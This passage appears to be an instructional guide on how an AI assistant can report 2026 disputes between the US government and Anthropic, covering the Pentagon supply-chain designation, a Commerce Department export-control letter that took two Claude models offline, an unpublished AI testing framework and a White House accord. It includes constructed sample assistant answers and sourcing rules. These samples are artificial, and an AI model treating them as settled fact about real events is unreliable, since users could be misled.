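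Michael posted on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". This was accurate, because the August judgment did not affect the section 4713 letter. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) made his statement sound like defiance.

| Measure | What it was meant to stop | Position in early December 2026 |
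|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Any use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | The San Francisco court found it to be unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | The San Francisco court ruled it unlawful |
| Section 3252 letter | Anthropic's supply of products for national security systems | The San Francisco court ruled it unlawful |
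| Section 4713 letter | Use of Anthropic's products by the Pentagon, and by contractors on its contracts | In force; the appeals court in Washington upheld it, and Anthropic wants a rehearing |

The rulings are compatible in their effects, but the judges disagreed. Part of the disagreement may come from the statutes, since an American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". That wording can't explain the courts' conflicting constitutional findings about why the same officials acted as they did in the same week. One court concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the other concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If a user asks about motive, the assistant should report both findings and say which court made each.

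### What Hegseth's post required of anyone

In March the government's lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors remained free to use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But they refused to agree to an injunction against the ban on all commercial activity, and said the department "will take action as needed". By the summer they had conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. They asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order the ban.

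The Northern District of California didn't accept this. It treated the post as an official decision that it could review, because the head of the department had announced a final decision in plain words and never withdrawn it. The Pentagon could also have enforced the decision without a formal order, by quietly giving no further contracts to companies that ignored it. The court then ruled the decision unlawful.

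An official's post is evidence of what the official said, but legal obligations depend on the operative document and the statute behind it. Hegseth wrote the post and signed the section 3252 letter within a week, so an assistant could not choose between them by seniority and had to ask what power he was using in each. The letter rested on a statute that let him exclude a supplier from certain contracts, whether or not he used it properly, but no statute let him forbid a company such as an airline from buying a chatbot.

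An assistant should still take an order seriously when it appears on social media. Trump's post had immediate effect inside the government. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. A Treasury employee who asked that week whether Claude was still available needed to know about the post, regardless of whether a court later found it legal. Companies also reacted, and one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

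### May a defence contractor still use Claude?

On 28 February an assistant had the two posts, the text of the likely statute and no sign of a formal designation. It could have answered:

> You can probably use Claude for now, but Pentagon work calls for caution. Defense Secretary Hegseth posted yesterday that military contractors may not do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. He didn't cite a law, and I haven't found a formal order. The Pentagon's main supply-chain statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, only lets it exclude suppliers from contracts for national security systems. The Pentagon could still pressure contractors informally, so I'd check with your contracting officer before relying on Claude for a Pentagon project.

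A week later the designation had become formal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that defence officials had notified the company on 4 March and that Amodei had promised to go to court. An assistant that had not found the letters themselves should have said so on 6 March:

> You may not be able to use Claude on Pentagon contracts, but other work is probably unaffected. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March that the company is a supply-chain risk. I haven't found the text of the notice, so I can't tell you exactly which contracts it covers. Hegseth's wider ban on any business with Anthropic appears to go beyond what the law allows, but he hasn't withdrawn it. Anthropic says it will sue.

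This answer does not promise that only national security systems are affected, and that caution would have proved right, because the section 4713 letter covered much more. By December the documents, the statutes and two court rulings allowed a firmer reply:

> You can't use Anthropic's products for work on Pentagon contracts because of a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which a federal appeals court upheld on 25 September 2026. You can use them for other work unless another contract or agency rule forbids it. Hegseth's wider ban has no statutory basis, as the government's lawyers conceded. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and I haven't found a decision on that request.

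The reply should be the same if the user asks Claude. It leaves out the June 2026 export-control letter, which temporarily took two Claude models offline, because the letter was a separate action under different law.

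## The export-control letter that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that night the company switched both off for everyone. Unlike Hegseth's post about Anthropic, which was public immediately, the letter did not become public until 16 June. Until then, an assistant had to rely on accounts from people who had seen the letter, and the most detailed account came from Anthropic, which objected to the letter.

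Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. Officials feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards.

### What was public before 16 June

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) on the evening of 12 June. It wrote that the government had ordered it to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, and that it therefore had to disable them for all customers. It said it had received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

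Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also described the letter that night. It named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as the sender and reported that Anthropic would need licences to export the models or transfer them within the country. The next day a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). So by 13 June an assistant had support from outside the company for the letter's existence, sender and rough contents, but not for its wording.

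Lawyers could already infer part of the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the "most likely" authority and pointed to the private letters that the department sends companies under it. Both inferences were correct, but the article described those letters as a tool against weapons of mass destruction, while Lutnick had relied on a provision about military intelligence.

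Reuters saw a copy of the letter on Monday 15 June, according to its story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 16 June, Bullock wrote in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (2026) that he had read the letter but the PDF wasn't public yet. Bloomberg published it the same day.

### How the letter differed from the descriptions

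*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg story, includes the letter's main sentence. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

| | The letter | Anthropic's statement of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic had to do | Get a licence first | Suspend access |
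| Who was affected | Any "foreign person" | Any "foreign national" |
| Where | Any destination worldwide, and foreign persons anywhere | Foreign nationals inside or outside the United States |
| Stated grounds | Laws on emerging technology and on military intelligence | "National security authorities" |

Under the statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the legal term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain other protected people. A German engineer with a green card is a foreign national in ordinary speech but not a foreign person under the statute, so Anthropic's wording would have led her to think the government had barred her from Fable.

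Anthropic probably wasn't trying to make the order sound broader. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to export rules, notes that people often use the two terms as synonyms, and Lutnick wrote of "foreign national employees" in a later letter. Other writers made worse mistakes. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the government had limited access to "US citizens". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* erred the other way by excluding all "lawful residents" from the definition. Without the word "permanent", that phrase seems to exempt people on temporary work visas, whom the letter covered.

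Anthropic's summary also left out the words "any destination worldwide". Read literally, they would cover an American citizen using Fable in Paris, if using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Axios had reported the letter's geographical reach on the first night, so its account was more complete on this point than Anthropic's.

Reuters and Bloomberg read the same letter and described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick had acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg wrote that he only cited the laws that allowed the restrictions and did not explain why they were necessary. The department must assert such a risk to use the military-intelligence provision, so the assertion is weak evidence of what had worried officials. Anthropic's complaint that the letter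 lacked specifics was fair.

### Who switched the models off

The Commerce Department required a licence only for foreign persons' access, but Anthropic decided to cut off everyone, including Americans at home. It gave its full reason on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Only Anthropic can confirm what its systems could do, but the claim is plausible because people don't normally have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

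Some headlines merged the two decisions. Fortune (2026) said a warning from Amazon had led the White House "to shut down" Mythos, which names the wrong part of the government and the wrong action. Bloomberg's headline distinguished them, saying that Anthropic had shut down access after a US order. Albergotti's statement that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models is literally true but makes the choice sound freer than it was.

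Lutnick may have wanted the shutdown anyway. According to an X post collected on the site Backlist and promoting a news story about the dispute, Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The post gives no source for the exchange. If the quotes are accurate, the government intended a result it hadn't ordered in writing. An assistant could then say that the government forced the models offline, but not that the letter ordered a worldwide shutdown.

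The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when access stopped. At 9:01 p.m. Eastern time he could still use Fable, although Anthropic had already published its statement. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a reply just before 9:58, and the 37th, at 9:59, returned an error that linked to the statement.

Willison's log is good evidence of when one customer lost access by one route, to within about a minute. He observed the event himself and published the raw output with its timestamps, so nobody has to trust his memory. The log can't establish that everyone lost access then. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) puts the shutdown at no later than 10 p.m., which is consistent with the log. An assistant that relied only on Anthropic's statement could have told a user at 9:30 that Fable was gone when it was still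 working.

### Whether the department had the power

The department had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

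An export rule can apply inside the United States through a "deemed export". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff.

The central question is whether someone who types a question into Claude and reads the reply has received controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown cited three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

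Harvard Law Review considered how the department might reply. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. But under the export rules, giving someone a finished program doesn't count as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By that analogy, the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into an export.

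These arguments make the department's case look weak. Bullock, who works at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. But the department had threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, and no court had suspended it. If a user asked in mid-June whether the restriction applied, an assistant should have said that it did, then explained the legal doubts.

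### Politico's account of the hours before the letter

Many later stories about the talks on 12 June lead back to a Politico report published the following evening, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Cai and Haslett described tense calls between Amodei and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They explained that they had granted their sources anonymity because the sources weren't authorised to discuss the episode.

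| Point in the report | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| Officials spent a frantic 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily | Two administration officials and a senior White House official, all unnamed |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns on Thursday 11 June | The same three people |
| Officials couldn't reach Amodei at first and heard that he was at a wellness retreat | Two of those officials; an Anthropic spokesperson called the retreat claim "absolutely false" |
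| Officials first asked for Amodei around noon on Friday, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes | One unnamed person close to Anthropic |
| Amodei then took part in three calls with senior officials | Two of the unnamed officials |
| The National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings | One unnamed White House official |

The company made the spokesperson's denial officially and will have to answer for it if it proves false, while nobody has to answer publicly for the unnamed officials' claims. Those claims still have some value, since the officials were in a position to know about the calls and the reporters knew who they were. But a reader can't tell whether Politico and Axios quoted the same official, so matching accounts in the two stories may come from one source.

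In Fortune's summary of Politico's reporting, senior White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. An official similarly told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that officials had spoken with the company "for hours early Friday". In the same article, an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

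The timing resolves much of the apparent conflict. A deadline of 90 minutes from 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Officials could have issued the ultimatum and then kept negotiating for the rest of the afternoon, so the hours of talks and the short deadline may both be real.

The phrase "early Friday" is harder to fit with a first request around noon, unless officials had spoken to other Anthropic staff that morning. The 24 hours of persuasion also look exaggerated, because part of that time went to internal discussion. In Politico's own account, senior officials met on Friday morning to decide on a response and tried to reach Amodei only afterwards.

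A statement deserves more weight when it doesn't help the speaker's side. The person close to Anthropic conceded that Amodei couldn't be reached for a while and that the company had offered other executives in his place. Officials complained of the same delay. An assistant can report the delay with some confidence and present the retreat as a claim that the company denies.

### What remained in dispute

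It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had called the risk minor and refused to fix the problem. Sacks is accountable for the claim because he made it under his own name, but that doesn't prove he heard the conversation. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Politico reported that Amodei disputed how serious the bypass was. Officials who wanted the model offline could have heard that as a refusal, while Anthropic may have thought it was correcting a misunderstanding.

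Anthropic's side gave inconsistent accounts of whether the government had approved Fable's release. On 13 June, a source close to the company said the government had not objected. Two days later, Axios reported Anthropic as saying it had received "explicit approval". Not objecting is weaker than approving, so an assistant that combined the two reports would have had to use the weaker claim or give both.

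The accounts of Amazon's warning differ too. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to a request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan's two sources said Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else, and that officials then encouraged him to tell Bessent. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, declined to share details. In all three versions, Amazon passed on a concern about the safeguards, and an assistant could safely state only that much.

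Albergotti reported another motive. According to one unnamed person, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in the talks about the controls. Both statements could be true, because officials may have had a reason they didn't mention. The letter's reference to military intelligence fits the China theory, but any letter citing that regulation would have included it.

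The administration also did not have a single view of Anthropic. Lawrence's (2026) headline, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, attributed to the administration what one unnamed senior official had told Fox Business. Five days later, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He may have meant its conduct after the letter, but an assistant that had reported the official's opinion as the administration's would have had to explain the contradiction.

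On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick when the government had first told Anthropic of its concerns and whether, before issuing the order, it had asked the company to pause. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is evidence that neither point was clear from the public record at the time.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Politico's sources had said Kessler was on some of the calls with Amodei, so he probably knew more about that afternoon than he told the committee.

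### How the 90-minute deadline became a fact

Axios first reported the deadline, citing one Anthropic source. Neither of Anthropic's two public statements mentions it. Herrera and Nolan cited a source familiar with the company for the claim that there was no warning, but in the next sentence they wrote without attribution that the Commerce Department "issued a 90-minute deadline". A reader could reasonably have thought they had confirmed the deadline.

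A month later, the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) changed the claim further, saying Anthropic had "roughly 90 minutes to comply with the direction". This puts the deadline after the letter, whereas the original source had put it before. Willison's log makes this version doubtful because it shows Fable still working more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

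An assistant that found all three pages in July might have concluded that a news site, a business magazine and a law firm agreed. Only the Axios article makes clear where the claim came from. When the earliest story attributes a detail and later ones don't, an assistant should restore the attribution: "According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes."

### The partial easing and the withdrawal

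In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not restore public access to Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) began by reporting that Anthropic's "most powerful models" were back online on a limited basis. Further down, it said that restrictions on Fable 5 hadn't changed and that Anthropic was still working to restore access to Mythos.

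On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day, so an assistant that treated the end of the legal restriction as the return of the product would have sent users to a model that was not yet available.

The two sides also described the terms differently. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that Lutnick's third letter based the withdrawal of the controls on commitments by Anthropic, such as reporting security risks and working with the government on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic's post of the same day presents similar commitments as a deeper collaboration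 and doesn't mention that right. Someone deciding whether to build a product on Fable would have wanted to know that the controls could return.

On 17 July, S&P Global still described the department as having "partially reversed" the restriction, a description that had been accurate for only four days in June.

### Answers for 13 June, 17 June and 1 July

On 13 June a user might have asked, "Has the US government banned Claude Fable?" The letter was still secret, so a good answer had to show where its description came from:

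> Fable 5 is offline for everyone, but the government doesn't appear to have ordered a full shutdown. Yesterday the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers, saying it had to do so to comply. The letter isn't public, so I'm relying on Anthropic's description and an Axios report. Officials reportedly feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagrees that this justified withdrawing the model.

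By 17 June the assistant could use the letter's own terms. It still didn't have Anthropic's explanation about checking nationality, which came on 30 June:

> The restriction doesn't apply to everyone. The Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published yesterday, requires Anthropic to get a licence before it exports Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or gives them to a "foreign person", a term that excludes US citizens and green-card holders. Anthropic switched the models off for all users, saying this was necessary to comply. Export-control experts question whether the department can restrict online access in this way, but the requirement is in force. There are conflicting accounts of the talks that preceded the letter, and most come from unnamed people.

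On 1 July the practical question was whether Fable was back:

> Yes, Anthropic is restoring access to Fable 5 today. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 yesterday, but can reimpose it. Fable has new safeguards, so an older model, Opus 4.8, will handle some requests, including some routine coding. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services may take longer. Mythos 5 remains limited to selected organisations.

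### When the assistant's maker is a party

People also ask Claude these questions, and its maker, Anthropic, was one side of the dispute. Anthropic prepared a later model, Claude Opus 5, for such questions in its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. In an extract that Willison (2026) published on 9 August, Anthropic gives the dates of the suspension and the return. It tells Claude to confirm them "accurately and matter-of-factly", not to share personal opinions about the controls, and to check for newer information when it can search.

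The extract is accurate, including its description of Anthropic as suspending access to comply. It also states that the events came after Claude's training cutoff, so Claude knows of them only from the notice. Claude has no inside information about Anthropic's dealings with the government, though a user might assume it does.

The extract is weakest on where Claude should send people for more information. It links only to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, in which the company argues that the order was unjustified. If Claude can't search, it is to suggest Anthropic's own site. A user who follows those directions will get correct dates but only Anthropic's side of the argument. Links to the published letter and to Lutnick's withdrawal would have been an easy improvement.

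Claude shouldn't ignore Anthropic's statements either. On 13 June the company was the best available source for when the letter arrived and roughly what it required, and the government could have exposed a false description by releasing the text. An assistant from any developer should have used Anthropic's account of those facts. Anthropic's view that the affair was "a misunderstanding" did not deserve the same trust, because no document could confirm it and the company had a strong interest in holding it.

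Praise from third parties needs the same care when it comes through the company. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Claude should attribute this claim to Anthropic unless it finds the researchers' own words. Axios quoted a security executive, Katie Moussouris, who found the government's response out of proportion to Amazon's report. Her opinion is useful because she had read the report, but she had received the report from Anthropic.

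Claude should tell users who ask about the letter that Anthropic made Claude. This gives them a reason to check the answer, but doesn't remove any bias from it. A more demanding test is to draft the answer as if the letter had gone to OpenAI and see whether anything but the names would change. The same test can show whether an assistant is being harsher on its own maker than the evidence warrants in order to look impartial. ChatGPT's answers about the letter need the same check because OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

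## The unpublished US framework for testing AI models

The White House finished a framework for testing new AI models around the end of July 2026 and was still refusing to publish it in early November. By comparison, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic stayed secret for four days. Whether AI companies now need the government's permission to release a model depends partly on what the framework requires. An assistant can't look that up, but it can read the order that called for the framework and find out how officials have behaved.

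### What the June order provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), is three pages long, so an assistant has little reason to rely on summaries. Trump gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The test would determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

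Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a new model is covered and give officials access to it. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The government would get access up to 30 days before these partners did.

Some reports gave the wrong end point for the 30 days. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described vetting for up to a month before "public release". Roll Call (2026) correctly reported the same day that the period ends when the model is released to trusted partners. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explained that public release usually comes after the partners have had the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

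Older pages may also give a different number of days. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise never to restrict a model. Officials can't cite the section as authority for a licensing scheme, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them, as section 5 confirms. The export-control letter sent to Anthropic ten days later relied on such powers.

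### What is known about the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same.

The next day officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported that the White House would not publish it. Semafor credited Axios but also cited people familiar with the meeting, who added that officials planned a public event to promote the framework.

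The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people. Several told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that it covers only closed models, which the public can't download and run. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art". In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had no process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release, and that the companies consulted were "essentially relying on memory". Their staff could probably remember whether the framework included open models, but an assistant shouldn't treat their descriptions of a definition as its exact wording.

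Better evidence came from the campaign to obtain the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition also asked the White House to publish it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished.

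Five days later the AI critic Gary Marcus announced that the government had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. The headline was *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), and the subheading was "Very partly". An assistant that read only the headline could have told users that the framework was becoming public.

In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives details from the government's letter of 30 October and its attached index. The government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, the day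 before the deadline.

Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it links to the letter, which Protect Democracy has posted. An assistant should open the letter and cite it instead of Bot Mutiny. The government's refusal is the best evidence that the framework exists, because the index lists the framework's title, length and date.

The index also changes what an assistant can say about secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared in August, when the framework was unpublished but the order described only the hacking test as classified. In October the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, so the headline fits the evidence better now than it did in August.

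The latest of these reports on the framework's status is from early November. An assistant asked about it in December should search again and, if it finds nothing newer, say that its information dates from early November.

### Whether voluntary testing amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created a "de facto" licensing system, in which companies need approval in practice though no law requires it. Conner (2026) made this argument in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 13 October. He had already made it at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An assistant that finds both pieces should count them as one source for the argument.

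In the longer article, Conner relies mainly on three events:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.
- On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It said it was doing so at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch.
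- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but he thinks the steps together do. Other companies saw what happened to Anthropic, so he thinks they would find it hard to refuse a request.

The administration has described its policy very differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents it as support for innovation and cyber defence. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House social media post denying that it was conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The firm wrote before the order had a number, and the Federal Register printed the numbered order on 5 June, so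 the post almost certainly came before the events Conner cites. An assistant would therefore almost certainly be wrong to present it as a reply to him.

There is good evidence that the events happened. OpenAI had a reason to blame someone else for a delayed launch, but the government could easily have contradicted a false account. The October index also supports OpenAI's account. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of the withheld records are messages telling AI companies which partners had clearance for early access to a covered model, and the earliest is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

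Conner's inference that the requests are really compulsory is less well supported. He writes that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic's side denies that the company refused to fix the problem with Fable. He also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order, although section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section. All three events took place before the framework was finished, so they can't show what it requires.

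An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The argument would matter a great deal to a company considering refusing, but it doesn't refute Conner, who worries that companies will comply without any legal requirement.

People with quite different politics have reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme de facto licensing on 26 June, and its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor much the same in August. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) was more cautious, warning that the system could become as prescriptive as licensing. Dislike of Trump therefore can't fully explain the argument. But these writers draw on many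 of the same events, so their agreement adds little evidence about what the government did.

Conner's description seems fair for the launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back until the government was satisfied. It is unknown whether the description fits the finished framework. The clearest test would be a case where a company released a covered model against the government's wishes, and none of his three examples is clearly such a case.

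### Wording for text, reported acts and inferences

An assistant can sort claims about the framework by what supports them, and each kind needs different wording. Some claims repeat a published text, some report an act that somebody witnessed or described, and others are a writer's conclusions.

| Claim | What it rests on | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| The order doesn't authorise licensing | Published text | "Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a licensing requirement." |
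| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | An act described by a named party | "OpenAI said on 26 June that it was limiting the launch at the government's request." |
| The framework leaves out open models | Unnamed people's account of a text | "People briefed on the framework told Axios in August that it excludes open models." |
| Officials told the government's AI testing centre to pause its public reports | An act described by unnamed people | "The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo." |
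| Testing is really licensing | Inference | "Adam Conner argues that the system works like licensing, because companies can't safely refuse the government's requests." |

An assistant should give the reasons for an inference as well as its author's name, so that the user can judge it. Inferences are hardest to spot when a writer states them as events. For example, Protect Democracy wrote that the executive branch "is now choosing which companies can release their products". This is a conclusion by a party to a lawsuit about a document that it hasn't been able to read. The group also wrote that the government had set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". An assistant can safely report that the government hasn't disclosed its legal basis. The record that officials listed on this point in the October index was a draft of the executive order with legal discussion, and they withheld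 it.

### The Accord on "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. A reader of a headline like Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* could easily think the companies had built such a system or agreed to limits on building one.

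The administration uses the name "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that an executive order issued with the Accord rebranded AI across federal agencies. The order left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). An assistant should give the official name once and explain it, as in "an accord on AI, which the administration calls 'Super Intelligence'".

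The word "accord" can also wrongly suggest a treaty. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, but the document creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala explained in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is also separate from the testing framework. A search for "White House releases AI framework" might well return stories about the Accord, and an assistant could wrongly conclude that the secret framework had been published.

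Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both dates are still ahead in early December, so an assistant can report what the companies have agreed to do. In February, it will have to look for evidence that they did it, because they may have missed the deadlines.

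### Writing an answer that ages well

People paste an assistant's answers into memos and read them months later. By then, they can't tell when "The White House still hasn't released its AI testing framework" was true. Words like "now", "recently" and "soon" cause the same problem. A dated statement, such as "As of early November 2026, the government was refusing to release the framework", remains accurate even if the text comes out the following week.

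Only claims that could stop being true need a date of this kind. The wording of the order Trump signed on 2 June won't change, although he could revoke it. The framework's status, the participating companies and the state of the lawsuit could all change at any time. Sources can also become outdated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains the order, but it is dated 9 July, so it can't cover a framework that officials finished three weeks later.

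An assistant also has to distinguish between "I didn't find it", "the government hasn't published it" and "it doesn't exist". A failed search supports only the first. By 3 August an official had said that the framework existed, and it has had an index entry since 30 October. Protect Democracy also asked for the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse, but the index lists no record described that way. The terms may not exist, or officials may have missed them or filed them under another description.

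Finally, the answer should mention what would change it. On 5 August a user might have asked what the new framework requires:

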